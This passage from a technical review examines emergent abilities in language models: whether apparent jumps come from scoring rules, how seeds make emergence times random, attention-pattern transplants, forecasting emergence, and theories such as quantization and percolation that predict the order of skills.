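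Wei and colleagues argued that nobody can predict emergent abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the reported jumps in ability came from the scoring rule.

Suppose a model gets each token of a ten-token answer right with probability $p$, independently of the others. Exact-match scoring gives credit only if the whole answer is right, so the model's average score is $p^{10}$.

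| Accuracy per token | Exact-match score | Wrong tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

From the top row to the bottom, accuracy per token rises by about a quarter, while the exact-match score rises more than eightfold. A weaker model with $p = 0.5$ gets half the tokens right but only about one complete answer in 1,000, so it will usually score zero on a test of 200 questions.

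Schaeffer and colleagues derived this kind of curve from a scaling law. If the loss per token falls as a power of the number of parameters $N$, then for an answer of $n$ tokens

$$p = e^{-(N/c)^{\alpha}}, \qquad \text{exact match} \approx p^{\,n} = e^{-n\,(N/c)^{\alpha}},$$

where $c$ is a positive constant and $\alpha$ is negative. Nothing in the formula changes abruptly, but for large $n$ the score stays near zero over a wide range of sizes and then climbs.

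Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3 models, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. Exact-match scores jumped when the answers were long. When they instead counted how many tokens had to change to correct each answer, the same outputs showed smooth improvement. With a larger set of questions, even the small models beat chance under exact matching. They also produced an apparent jump in networks that compress and reconstruct images, by counting an image as reconstructed only if the error fell below a cutoff.

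"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also found that over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, appeared under one of two scoring rules: exact match, or a multiple-choice grade that gives full credit if the right option gets the highest probability and none otherwise.

The argument has limits. Errors are not independent. If a model gets 90 per cent of its answers entirely right and the rest entirely wrong, its per-token accuracy and exact-match score are both 0.90, whereas independent errors would give an exact-match score of 0.35. The GPT-3 experiment also had only four model sizes, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next, so we cannot tell how smooth the improvement was between them. Partial credit may also shrink a jump without removing it. If we treat each answer in three-digit addition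 as three independent digits, GPT-3's jump from 8 to 80 per cent becomes a rise from about 43 to 93 per cent per digit.

Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities, only that some reported ones were mirages.

### Jumps that remain under continuous scoring

Wei replied, as reported in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, that only the right answer matters in arithmetic. That is fair from a user's point of view, but it does not make the jump unpredictable, because a forecaster can predict accuracy per token and raise it to the tenth power to get the accuracy on a ten-token answer. In the same article, Alex Tamkin of Anthropic made the stronger point that some jumps remain when the task takes one step or the measure is continuous.

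Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, rescored their models on MMLU, a large set of four-option exam questions, using a continuous measure, the probability that the models gave to the right option. This probability stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats, the same threshold as for accuracy, and then rose.

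A third measure, the Brier score, did improve before the threshold. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, so lower is better. With four options, a model that puts all its confidence in a wrong one scores 2, and a model that gives each a probability of 25 per cent scores 0.75. Du and colleagues found that the early improvement did not take the score below 0.75, so the models had become less confident in wrong answers without knowing more of the right ones. Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score to make the jumps of the LaMDA models disappear, so part of that smoothness could have the same cause.

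Scoring therefore explains jumps on tasks with long answers and no partial credit, and on tests too small to catch rare successes. It can't explain a jump in the probability of a single correct token, because that measure involves no multiplying across tokens and no cutoff. It also can't explain the rise in Olsson and colleagues' measure of context use when induction heads formed, because that measure is in nats of loss. Such jumps are real, but they need not be phase transitions, since two components that multiply together are enough to produce a jump.

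### Two-peaked results at a fixed size

Most published scaling curves show one trained model at each size, so they can't show how results vary with the random seed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers and found that, at some sizes, runs that differ only in their seed split into two groups, one that has the ability and one that does not.

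Suppose, for example, that a failed training run scores 0 and a successful one scores 90 per cent, and that the chance of success rises from 10 to 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent across five model sizes. The average score over many runs then rises evenly, from 9 to 27, 45, 63 and 81 per cent. But a researcher who trains one model of each size sees only scores of 0 or 90 per cent. The score may jump at the second size or the fifth, or jump and then fall back, and in every case the curve looks as if scale caused an abrupt change.

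Zhao and colleagues found roughly this pattern when they trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 random seeds for each model size. The most common score jumped at a certain size, while the average score and, for the most part, the share of runs scoring above 20 per cent rose more evenly. But no run succeeded until the model had three layers, or two attention heads per layer, at which point a group of successful runs appeared abruptly. Most runs succeeded only at sizes well above that minimum, so a curve based on single runs would tend to overestimate how large a model has to be to learn the task.

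Zhao and colleagues also scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, which varies continuously. The two groups remained, so the split is not a product of exact-match scoring.

Training 200 large language models was impractical, so for a more realistic test they took a finished model with 500 million parameters, replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random numbers, and continued training on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. With 5 per cent MMLU questions, most runs scored near zero. With 10 per cent, some stayed near zero and others scored 25 per cent or more, and with over 20 per cent, all of them did about as well as guessing or better. When they used a model three times the size, the runs at 10 per cent no longer split into two groups. However, the runs that scored near zero had failed to answer in the required multiple-choice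 format, so the random variation was mostly in the ability to follow a format and less in knowledge of the subjects.

In a grammar task, extra layers made models apply a rule consistently but did not determine which rule they learned. To turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a question, a model must move "does", the verb of the main clause, rather than the first auxiliary in the sentence. The training examples of questions fitted both rules. Models with three layers clustered around 70 per cent. With six layers, most runs scored 100 per cent and some scored 0, because each run applied one of the rules consistently.

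These results complicate the use of training loss to predict when a capability will emerge. Across the 80 runs in the MMLU experiment, the distribution of general training loss had one smooth peak, while the distribution of loss on exam questions had several, so runs with similar training loss differed in ability. Du and colleagues found the opposite, that models of several sizes had about the same score when they had the same loss. They trained larger models from scratch, but ran each setting only once, so they could have missed a split between runs with the same setting.

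### Dating emergence in 50 training runs

Zhao and colleagues compared finished models. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked whether the moment during training when an ability appears also varies with the seed. They used ten training runs for each of five sizes of Pythia model, with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters.

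Each test was a single prompt $x$ with one correct next token $y^*$. In the copying test, for example, the prompt contained a string of digits and then the same string again without its last digit, which the model had to supply. If $p_t$ gives the model's probabilities at training step $t$, the point of emergence is

$$t^* = \min\{\,t : \arg\max_{y}\, p_t(y \mid x) = y^*\,\},$$

the first step at which the correct token is the model's most likely output. If the model still failed at step 143,000, the end of training, they counted the capability as not having emerged.

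To avoid testing all 154 checkpoints, Baherwani and colleagues used a binary search, which halves the range of candidate checkpoints with each test. This works only if a model never loses the ability after gaining it. They report that this condition held in their runs, although other work on Pythia has found that induction heads in the 70-million-parameter model weaken late in training. They dated the ability's emergence to the midpoint between the first successful checkpoint and the one before it.

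Copying emerged at widely different times in training runs of the same model size, and some of the smaller models never learned it. Larger models learned it earlier on average, and all ten runs at each of the 160 and 410 million parameter sizes succeeded. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 26 per cent. Three other abilities followed the same general pattern: completing a word that had appeared earlier in the text, continuing a numbered list, and naming the person who receives something in a sentence with two names. Even models with about 124 million parameters often lacked the last of these abilities.

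The test for emergence is all-or-nothing, so Schaeffer and colleagues' objection could apply to the emergence dates. But Baherwani and colleagues also tracked the probability of the correct token, which stayed very low and then shot up between one checkpoint and the next. After the first 1,000 steps, those checkpoints are 1,000 steps (about 2.1 billion tokens) apart, so a rise spread evenly over 900 steps would look just as abrupt.

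The source of the randomness is also unclear. Baherwani and colleagues attribute it to the initial parameters, but the extra runs come from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which varied both the initial parameters and how documents were shuffled and packed into batches. Either change could have affected the timing of the gains.

### Transplanting attention patterns

To find out what changes when a capability emerges, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint that passed a test with the last one that failed. An attention head's output is the product $SV$ of its table of attention weights, $S$, and the information available at each position, $V$. They ran the prompt through the later checkpoint and copied one head's table, $S'$, into the same head of the earlier checkpoint, so that the head computed $S'V$. They left the rest of the earlier model unchanged.

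They transplanted one head's attention pattern at a time and ranked the heads by how much each transplant raised the probability of the correct token. They left out any head whose attention to the first token had increased from every position in the prompt, because many heads attend to that token by default when no other token is relevant. Transplanting the patterns of the top 16 heads together gave the earlier checkpoint most of the later one's performance without further training. Transplanting fewer heads had a smaller effect. In the copying test, one of the important heads attended to the preceding token and another attended to the token that the model should copy. Heads of these two kinds form an induction circuit.

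So the earlier checkpoint could already do most of the task except attend to the right position. This is causal evidence, whereas a head forming at the same time as an ability would only be a correlation. But the result overstates what the earlier checkpoint could do. On a copying test, an attention pattern that points at the right digit nearly supplies the answer, and Baherwani and colleagues chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt they then used to show the result.

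The date also depended on the prompt. The 410-million-parameter models became able to complete different examples of the same copying task at different steps. Of the heads ranked in the top 16 for either of two such examples, about 23 per cent were in the top 16 for both, against 5 per cent expected by chance. Baherwani and colleagues suspect that a model learns how to copy separately from when to copy. If so, some of the scatter between runs comes from the choice of prompt, and if a test averaged over many prompts, the date would vary less between runs and performance would rise more slowly.

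### Why some patterns take so long to find

Ordinary text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues built two artificial tasks that do.

In one task, the model is given 16 random bits and must predict 16 more. Each new bit records whether three particular input bits contain an odd or even number of ones. The choice of three stays fixed throughout a training run, and the model has to learn it. The loss stayed flat for long stretches, then dropped when the model learned which input bits determine one of the output bits. In the case examined closely, two attention heads concentrated their attention on the right bits at that moment. Runs with other random seeds learned the output bits in a different order and at different times.

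Sparsity, the share of the inputs that matter, had a large effect. With eight input bits, the models could learn any version of the task. With 16, they had the most trouble when about half of the inputs mattered. With 32, they almost always failed within 10,000 steps unless each output depended on just one input or on all of them.

The number of possible patterns may explain this. There are 560 ways to choose three bits out of 16, 12,870 ways to choose eight out of 16, and about 600 million ways to choose 16 out of 32. But there are only 32 ways to choose one bit out of 32, and one way to choose all 32. Partly correct guesses also don't help in this task, because a set with one bit missing predicts the output no better than a coin toss. Most patterns in language are probably easier to learn, since attending to roughly the right place already helps a little.

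The other task used rows of coloured cells, in which each new cell depends on three neighbouring cells in the row above. The pattern is equally simple for rows of any length, but longer rows produced a longer plateau, and with rows of 512 cells no model made any progress in 10,000 steps. Using more colours or more rules mostly did not change the plateau's length. Biasing attention towards the right cells throughout training nearly eliminated the plateau, so the difficulty was finding the pattern.

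More heads helped on both tasks. Baherwani and colleagues think that each head searches independently, so extra heads make it more likely that one finds the pattern. This would explain why larger models learn earlier. Another possible explanation is that larger models reach any given loss sooner. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) found that larger models needed fewer training examples to learn to recall and continue an earlier sequence, but that models of every size gained this ability at about the same loss.

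Neither artificial task includes a content-dependent attention pattern like that of an induction head, and Baherwani and colleagues warn that such patterns may behave differently.

### Predicting a distribution instead of a date

Suppose Baherwani and colleagues are right about the search, and each of $H$ heads has the same small chance $r$ of finding the pattern at each step. The share of runs that have not yet learned it after $t$ steps is then

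$$P(t^* > t) = e^{-t/\bar{t}}, \qquad \bar{t} = \frac{1}{Hr},$$

where $\bar{t}$ is the average wait. If the average wait equals the length of training, 37 per cent of runs finish without the capability. If it is half as long, 14 per cent do, and if it is a quarter as long, 2 per cent. One number therefore accounts for both findings about larger models, that they learn earlier and that they fail less often. It also suggests that some of the runs in which copying never emerged would have learned it with more training.

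Even a theory that gave $\bar{t}$ exactly would predict only loosely when the next run will learn the capability. In this model, 80 per cent of runs learn it between 0.1 and 2.3 times the average wait, or between about 4,000 and 82,000 steps if the average is 36,000. The theory would still be testable, because it predicts how the average changes with the number of heads and what share of runs will not have learned the capability by any given step. A developer could use it to decide how often to test a model, or to estimate how likely a dangerous ability is to appear before training ends.

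Real waits seem to vary less than the simple model implies. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) reports waiting times for three seeds under each of several settings, with a standard deviation between 22 and 71 per cent of the average, compared with 100 per cent in the simple model. The comparison covers only settings in which all three runs finished within 50,000 steps, so it may leave out the longest waits. Despite the scatter, larger datasets meant longer waits at every learning rate where more than one dataset size could be compared. The paper attributes the scatter to random escape from a saddle, a region where the loss is nearly flat and the direction of improvement is hard to find.

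How well early measurements can predict the timing of a sudden gain depends on where the randomness comes from. In the linear network solved by Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, which also starts near a saddle, all the randomness is in the initial weights, so measuring the right combination of them at step zero would be enough to calculate when the gain will occur in that run. If the randomness instead comes from the order of the data, an early measurement cannot capture the effect of data the network has yet to see. Comparing runs that share initial weights but differ in data order with runs that share data order but differ in initial weights would show how much each contributes.

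How much the date varies also depends on what researchers measure. Changing the seed hardly moved the dates that Aoyama and colleagues recorded for induction heads. They scored the best head in each model on random sequences, whereas Baherwani and colleagues dated a model's output on one prompt. The benchmark results of van der Wal and colleagues show a similar pattern. Their runs of a given size reached similar average accuracy, with two exceptions at 410 million parameters, but the models differed on which questions they got right. On a scale where 0 means that two models' answers agree no more often than by chance and 1 means that they always agree, runs with different seeds ended at only about 0.5.

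### Forecasting the date once training has begun

A single run may become predictable partway through. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small transformers on an artificial language with the same recipe but different seeds. The models learned to copy a repeated pattern between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The first part of the induction circuit is an attention head that records, at each token, which token came before it. The step at which this head passed a set score predicted the order in which the runs would learn to copy almost exactly (rank correlation 0.977), typically 975 steps in advance. The training loss ranked the runs equally well, but only 50 steps in advance.

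Howe then fixed the forecasting rule before applying it to new models, some with a wider network and others trained on a different language. In 19 of 20 runs, the capability emerged within the 300-step forecast range. This is one of the few forecasts based on a model's internals that were recorded before the event.

The rule failed when Howe halved either the learning rate or the batch size, because each change more than doubled the gap between the warning and the event. A ratio worked better. Across 80 runs, the first head passed its threshold after about 84 per cent of the steps leading up to the event, so the forecast is 1.19 times the step at which the warning comes. The rule also gave false alarms in a language where looking at the preceding token is useful for reasons other than copying. Howe made copying impossible to learn in ten runs, but the head still formed and triggered a false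 alarm in each one. Requiring a faint trace of copying behaviour as well eliminated all ten false alarms.

So part of the apparent randomness is information that researchers had not looked for. But the warning comes late, works only for a circuit whose parts are already known, and does not explain when the first head appears. Prediction looks harder for failures that nobody has broken down into parts. In the two exceptional runs of van der Wal and colleagues, parameter statistics were unusual long before scores fell, but they could not reliably forecast the final scores until at least step 120,000 of 143,000.

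### What these tests leave open about reasoning

Baherwani and colleagues tested models with fewer than a billion parameters on prompts that need one correct token. Reasoning through a problem takes hundreds or thousands of tokens, and developers strengthen it with reinforcement learning, which the Pythia models never had. A model can also correct an earlier mistake as it reasons, so one wrong token need not make the final answer wrong.

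Exact-match scoring can also make gradual improvement in reasoning look sudden. If a solution takes 20 steps and any error makes it wrong, raising the reliability of each step from 90 to 99 per cent raises the share of correct solutions from 12 to 82 per cent. A sudden gain on a reasoning test may therefore not require a new circuit.

Even if every component of reasoning emerged at random, the date when reasoning itself emerged would depend on how the components combine. Suppose there are ten components, each with the random waiting time described above and the same average. If a model needs all ten, reasoning emerges only when the slowest component does. The average wait is then 2.9 times as long, but the spread falls from 100 to about 43 per cent of the average, so the date is relatively easier to predict. If any one of the ten is enough, the average wait is a tenth as long and the relative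 spread stays the same. Nobody knows which case is closer to how a large model learns to reason, and testing whether a small model can copy a digit would not settle it.

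## Whether the structure of the training data predicts the order of skills

Random waits make it hard to predict when a capability will emerge, but they affect predictions of order less. Suppose a network needs 10,000 steps on average to find one attention pattern and 100,000 to find another, and both waits are as random as in the search model of Baherwani and colleagues. The network would then find the harder pattern first in one run in eleven. If the averages were 10,000 and 20,000 steps, it would do so in one run in three. A theory that predicts the average waits correctly will therefore usually predict the order correctly, provided the averages are far apart.

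Researchers have proposed several theories to derive this ranking from the training data, usually in terms of skills. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) uses "skill" loosely to mean any reusable ability that helps with predictions on many examples. A capability may need one skill or many.

### Frequency and the smooth loss curve

The simplest theory says that networks learn the most frequently used skills first. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, assume that skills are discrete, so that a network either has one or lacks it, and that the frequencies with which text calls for them follow a power law. They call these discrete skills quanta. The $k$-th most common one helps with a share

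$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

of all predictions, where $\alpha$ is positive and $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ is the constant that makes the shares add up to one. Suppose each skill lowers the loss from $b$ to $a$ on the predictions that use it. A network that has learned the $n$ most common skills then has the loss

$$L_n = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k \;\approx\; a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\, n^{-\alpha}.$$

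This is a smooth power law, even though the network learns each skill in a jump. With $\alpha = 1$, for example, the most common skill accounts for 61 per cent of the removable loss, the tenth for 0.6 per cent and the hundredth for 0.006 per cent. The first jump would be obvious, but the hundredth would be lost in the noise of any loss curve. A smooth loss curve is therefore not evidence that the network learns gradually.

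The model also predicts when each skill is learned, if we assume that the time needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to how often it comes up. If the first skill takes $T$ steps, the $k$-th takes $T k^{\alpha+1}$. With $\alpha = 1$, the tenth skill is learned after $100T$ steps and the hundredth after $10{,}000T$.

Michaud and colleagues tested this on artificial data made of 500 subtasks, whose frequencies followed a power law with $\alpha = 0.4$. Each subtask was an odd-or-even problem like that of Baherwani and colleagues, with three relevant bits out of 100. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped. The drops came roughly in order of frequency, and together they produced a smooth overall loss curve. However, the subtasks were designed to be equally hard, so little besides frequency could determine the order.

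Nobody has a list of the skills in real text to count, so Michaud and colleagues looked for them by taking 10,000 tokens that a small Pythia model predicted well and computing the gradient of the loss for each one. They grouped tokens with similar gradients, assuming that the model handles them with the same components. Some groups matched recognizable skills, such as continuing a numerical sequence. Based on how loss falls with model size, the theory predicts that group sizes should shrink as a power law with an exponent of about 1.08. The measured exponent was 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, so the result is compatible with the theory but also with a wide range of alternatives.

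Losses on individual tokens are evidence against the simplest version of the quantization model. On some tokens the loss dropped at one particular model size, but on most it improved at several. Michaud and colleagues suggest that this is because most tokens draw on several quanta. But much of what networks learn may not be discrete at all, and they say discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), models built up internal features gradually before they suddenly mastered a task, which is another reason to be cautious about that assumption.

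Frequency can't fully explain timing either. In experiments by Aoyama and colleagues, more frequent repetition did not make induction heads form significantly earlier. In the artificial tasks of Baherwani and colleagues, how long a skill took to emerge depended heavily on how many positions the model had to search. A model may well learn a rare skill that is easy to find before a common one that is hard to find.

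Even if frequency did determine the order of skills, it would not determine when each one is learned. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) describes a "domino" model in which skills are learned one after another, each taking about as long as the last. This model predicts the same order as the quantization model, so a test of order could not distinguish them. But with $\alpha = 1$, the hundredth skill is learned after $100T$ steps in the domino model and $10{,}000T$ in the quantization model.

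Scaling exponents could help distinguish the domino model from the quantization model. The domino model predicts that loss falls with training time at the same power as with the number of parameters, while the quantization model predicts a smaller power for time. When a model reads each text once, the amount of data can stand in for training time. In the formula that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, the exponent for parameters is 0.34, so the quantization model implies an exponent of $0.34/1.34 \approx 0.25$ for data, and the domino model implies 0.34. The fitted exponent for data is 0.28, somewhat closer to the quantization model's prediction. However, *Physics of Skill Learning* interprets the published results as a better match for the domino model, so this evidence is not decisive.

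### Skills made of other skills

The quantization model treats skills as independent, but Michaud and colleagues concede that a hierarchy of dependencies might be more realistic. If one skill depends on others, the data could determine the order in which skills are learned through those dependencies as well as through frequency.

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, studied this with diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Each image showed a large or small circle or triangle in red or blue. The researchers trained the models on four of the eight combinations, then asked them to generate the other four. The models correctly generated combinations that differed from the nearest training example in one attribute after about 20 passes through the data. The combination that differed in two attributes took about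 40 passes, and the ability to generate it appeared suddenly.

Three classifiers judged the shape, colour and size of each generated image, and the score was the product of their probabilities. If shape and size are each right with probability 0.95 and colour with probability 0.05, the average is 0.65, which makes the model look as if it has nearly finished learning, but the product is only 0.045. If colour rises to 0.95, the average rises to 0.95 and the product to 0.86. Colour was the last attribute that the models in the experiment learned to control, so the composite ability appeared only once they had learned it.

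As with exact-match scoring, the multiplication creates the jump, so a forecaster should track the attributes separately and watch the slowest one.

Okawa and colleagues also give a formula for a composite ability whose parts arrive at random. If each of $n$ parts has the same independent chance $p$ of appearing at every step and never disappears, the probability of having all of them after $t$ steps is

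$$P = \left(1 - (1-p)^t\right)^n.$$

With $p = 0.001$, a model needs 693 steps for an even chance of having one part, 2,703 for ten and 4,973 for a hundred, because the delay grows only with the logarithm of $n$. A hundred basic abilities form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, so many composite abilities could become available within a fairly short stretch of training.

All of this assumes that a network can combine the parts it has learned, but this assumption failed in one of Okawa and colleagues' experiments. They chose the four training combinations so that every attribute value appeared, but one appeared only with triangles. The data therefore did not show that this value could vary separately from shape. The model then drew triangles when asked for circles with that value, and fine-tuning on a missing combination did not fix this.

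The models learned to change colour after seeing about ten examples of the relevant combination, but learned to change shape only once the number of examples passed a distinct threshold. Okawa and colleagues suggest that developers who want to keep a harmful ability out of a model might not have to remove every example of it. They also warn against applying results from coloured shapes directly to large models. In a test on photographs of faces, the order largely held, but the model learned one new combination before those in its training data. They attribute this to the dataset's imbalance between women and men.

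*How Compositional Generalization and Creativity Improve as Diffusion Models are Trained* (2025) found a similar progression with simple grammars, in which low-level rules join small pieces and higher-level rules join the results. The models learned the rules level by level. The output of models trained on web text and ordinary photographs also became coherent over longer distances as training went on.

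In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) study how skills combine in language models. They take the scaling laws as given, rather than modeling training, and work out what a falling loss implies about skills if each piece of text requires a random handful of them. They measure understanding with multiple-choice questions about each text, and a wrong answer counts against every skill the text requires.

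The wrong answers might be concentrated on certain skills in some unknown way. Arora and Goyal draw a graph linking skills to texts and prove that, because skills are mixed randomly across texts, most skills can have only a modest share of their texts among the failures. They extend the result to combinations of skills by joining texts together. If a model fails on 10 per cent of texts, about 19 per cent of pairs of texts contain a failure. When the failure rate on single texts falls to 5 per cent, the rate for pairs falls to about 10 per cent, and the model is guaranteed to be as competent at pairs of skills as it previously was at single skills.

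Under the scaling laws, increasing both parameters and data tenfold roughly halves the part of the loss that a better model could remove. Three such increases would therefore take a model from competence at single skills to competence at groups of eight. With 10,000 skills there are around $10^{32}$ such groups, far more than any training set could contain, so the model must be competent at combinations it never saw.

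This argument concerns finished models of increasing size, and it predicts gradual improvement, not jumps. Like the quantization model, it predicts that frequent skills tend to come sooner. But Arora and Goyal say that their theory cannot predict how fast the loss falls within a particular field such as mathematics, and a developer would need to know that to rank mathematical skills against others. The theory also leaves out prerequisites. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) adds them to a similar graph by arranging skills in layers, where a model can acquire an advanced skill only after certain simpler ones.

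### An artificial language with three phases

*A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to predict from the training data when a skill will emerge. It introduces an artificial language with two kinds of regularity. A grammar determines which parts of speech can follow one another, and type constraints determine which words make sense together. For example, a man can walk and a telephone can ring, but a telephone can't walk.

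The main version has 900 entities, such as "man", and 18,000 descriptive properties, such as "tall", divided into ten classes. Any property of a class makes sense with any entity of that class, but the training sentences pair each entity with only 15 per cent of those properties, so the model has to infer the rest. Lubana and colleagues trained a small two-layer transformer on a constant stream of new sentences. It had to write sentences freely, unscramble sentences, and build sentences around given words.

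Training went through three phases. The model learned the grammar within about 100 steps. After about 1,000 steps, just as its grammar first reached its best level, it went from almost never matching verbs with suitable subjects and objects to doing so perfectly. Its ability to unscramble sentences jumped shortly afterwards. Matching entities with descriptive properties took longer. The score stayed a little above the 10 per cent expected from guessing among ten classes, and started to climb only in the third phase. By then, remembering the pairs it had seen could have given the model a score of about 15 per cent, or 20 at best. It reached 30 to 35 per cent, so it must have been inferring pairs it had never seen.

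Lubana and colleagues use the scores for grammar and type constraints as order parameters, because changes in these scores roughly show when performance on the narrower tasks will jump. In their view, these regularities emerge and the abilities that depend on them follow, sometimes with a delay.

### When a giant cluster forms

To explain the third phase, they draw entities as dots on the left and properties as dots on the right, with a line joining each entity to every property it is paired with in a training sentence. Suppose the model has read that doctors laugh, that doctors sleep and that lawyers laugh, but never that lawyers sleep. A chain of lines still leads from "lawyer" through "laugh" and "doctor" to "sleep". If the model can follow such chains, it can infer every pair within a connected cluster. The third phase would then begin at percolation, when a giant cluster forms.

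The threshold follows from a short calculation. Let there be $E$ entities and $K$ properties, and let each of the $EK$ possible links exist with probability $p$, independently of the rest. An entity has $pK$ links on average, and each property at the other end leads on to about $pE$ further entities. One trip across and back therefore turns one entity into

$$R = pK \times pE = p^2 EK$$

new ones. If $R$ is below 1, the chain soon dies out, having reached $1/(1-R)$ entities on average, counting the one it started from. If $R$ is above 1, the chain can keep growing until it takes in a sizeable share of the whole graph. The threshold lies at $R = 1$, which gives

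$$p_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{EK}}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p_c\,EK = \sqrt{EK} \ \text{links}.$$

With 1,000 entities and 10,000 properties, $p_c$ is about 0.00032, so the threshold is about 3,160 of the ten million possible links. Just below it, at 2,850 links, an entity's cluster contains only about five entities on average. The table shows what happens above the threshold.

| Links | Entities in the giant cluster | Properties in it | Pairs the model could infer |
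|---|---|---|---|
| 3,160 (threshold) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3,480 | 26% | 9% | 2% |
| 4,740 | 76% | 30% | 23% |
| 6,320 | 94% | 45% | 42% |

These figures apply in the limit of a very large graph, where the cluster's share grows continuously from zero, so the transition is second-order. It also meets the stricter standard for a phase transition because it has an order parameter and a threshold, and it gets sharper as the graph grows.

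Each new training sentence can add a link, so the theory predicts that the third phase begins after a number of steps proportional to $\sqrt{EK}$. Lubana and colleagues trained models on versions of the language with between 14,800 and 38,800 properties. Over that range, the transition should come about 1.6 times later if the delay grows with the square root of the number of properties, and 2.6 times later if it grows in direct proportion. When they divided the number of steps by $\sqrt{K}$, the transitions in the different curves lined up. As expected, the number of properties did not affect when the models learned the grammar or the use of verbs.

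Unusually, a calculation from the structure of the data gave the right rule for how a skill's emergence time shifts, with no exponent fitted to training runs.

### Where the percolation analogy is loose

The theory predicts how the timing of the transition shifts but not the step at which it occurs, and a rough count suggests that the transition comes well after the model has seen enough data to reach the theoretical threshold. For 900 entities and 18,000 properties, the threshold is about 4,000 links between them, and dividing them into ten separate classes leaves that total unchanged. The model read 128 sentences per step, about a quarter of which described an entity, so it would have seen 4,000 links after about 130 steps. The measured transitions came after roughly 1,000 to 7,000 steps, depending on the number of properties.

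Perhaps the model has to see a pair several times before it counts as a link. Lubana and colleagues assume at least four times in a separate estimate of what memory alone could achieve. But that would change the exponent. After $t$ sentences spread over $N$ possible pairs, the number of pairs seen at least $r$ times grows roughly as $N(t/N)^r$. Since $N$ is proportional to $K$ and the threshold to $\sqrt{K}$, the transition should come at

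$$t \propto K^{\,1 - 1/(2r)}.$$

For $r = 1$ this gives the observed square root. For $r = 4$ the exponent is 0.875, which would delay the transition by a factor of 2.3 over the tested range instead of 1.6. So $r = 1$ fits the exponent but predicts the transition far too early, and raising $r$ to correct the timing makes the exponent too large. The delay may come from something else, such as the time the network needs to build a mechanism for following chains.

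Lubana and colleagues note that the match with percolation is exact only if the network can take unlimited steps of inference. Near the threshold, the chains that hold a giant cluster together are long, and a two-layer transformer probably can't trace them link by link. The researchers call the agreement a "strong qualitative match", which seems fair.

The narrower tasks do not follow the same rule. The ability to unscramble descriptive sentences emerged at a time proportional to $K^{1.5}$, or about 4.2 times later at the largest $K$ tested than at the smallest. Lubana and colleagues do not explain this scaling. The percolation threshold would therefore give the wrong forecast for how the emergence time of unscrambling changes with $K$, even though the task depends on the same regularity.

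Real text would also break some of the assumptions. Its links are very unevenly spread, since common words occur with a huge range of others. The general version of the formula can account for this, and it gives a lower threshold when links are very uneven. A more serious problem is that the classes in the experiment shared no links. In a real corpus, one children's story about a walking telephone would join two classes into a single cluster, and a model that treated every chain as valid would predict that telephones can do whatever people can. Language models must therefore take into account how many chains support an inference, which simple percolation leaves out.

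### The Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis

The theories above rest mostly on small models and artificial data. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for a predictable order of skills in real pretraining. Under their Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis, models acquire skills in a stable order that reflects how complex tasks build on simpler ones, even though nobody arranges the training text into a curriculum.

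The researchers wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string, forming a plural, translating a word and naming a country's capital. They then chained some of these into 38 composite tasks, such as putting a verb into its "-ing" form and capitalising it, so that "run" becomes "RUNNING". They ran the tasks on about 20 checkpoints from each of ten models, which came from four families (OLMo-2, OLMo-3, LLM360 and Pythia) and had between 410 million and 13 billion parameters. They counted a task as having emerged at the first checkpoint where the model got 80 per cent of the answers exactly right.

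The models learned skills in a similar order. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.81 over the 45 pairs of models and never fell below 0.64. Copying came first, simple changes to strings, word forms and translation tended to follow, and multi-step arithmetic and harder reasoning came late. Even the two LLM360 models, one trained largely on code and the other on ordinary language, had a correlation of 0.87.

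This is good evidence for a shared order, but the agreement depends on using a fixed pass mark. When Liu and colleagues instead counted a task as learned once a model reached half or 80 per cent of its own best score, the average correlation dropped to about 0.5, and for some pairs it was below 0.1. They argue that a weak model can reach 80 per cent of its best score without being able to do the task, which is a sensible reason to prefer the fixed mark.

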